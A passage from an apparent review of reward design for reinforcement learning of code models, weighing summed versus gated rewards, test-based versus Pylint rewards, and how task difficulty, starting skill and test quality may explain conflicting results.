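These mixtures don't test what Masud and colleagues recommend in their survey, however. They warn against sums in which a high similarity score can offset a failed test, and they prefer a gate or filter. Ouyang and colleagues added their rewards together, but suggest gates and better-chosen weights as a remedy. Masud and colleagues also found that fixed sums were common and that researchers rarely reported putting the parts on a common scale first. They ask researchers to report how much their results change with the weights.

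### What could explain the disagreement?

Task difficulty is the explanation with the most direct evidence. Ouyang and colleagues varied the difficulty of the training tasks and, separately, added hints that made hard tasks easier without replacing them. The hints helped training with tests much more consistently than training with Pylint, as one would expect if too few successes had been holding back training with tests. Both experiments need repeated runs, because several of the effects are no larger than the change from adding a nearly constant format reward.

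A model's starting skill matters in principle because it determines how often the policy succeeds on a given task. DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder responded differently to the same rewards, but they also differ in training data and development, so skill may not be the reason. The text-to-SQL experiment tests this more directly because it compared the same models with and without supervised training before reinforcement learning. With supervised training first, the graded reward's advantage fell from 1.5 points to zero for the smaller model but grew from 0.9 to 2.1 for the larger one. If stronger starting models simply needed partial credit less, both advantages should have shrunk.

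None of these experiments varied the quality of the tests. Arctic-SWE and other projects mentioned earlier compared weaker tests with stronger ones, but didn't include a reward based on form. Weak tests could explain why DiffuCoder seems to have got worse when trained with test rewards. To find out, researchers would have to train it from the same checkpoint with each of three rewards (the original AceCode tests, stricter tests and Pylint) and repeat each run several times. If the problem was that incorrect programs were passing, stricter tests should close most of the gap with Pylint. If the problem was that too few programs passed, even fewer would pass stricter tests, and the gap would remain.
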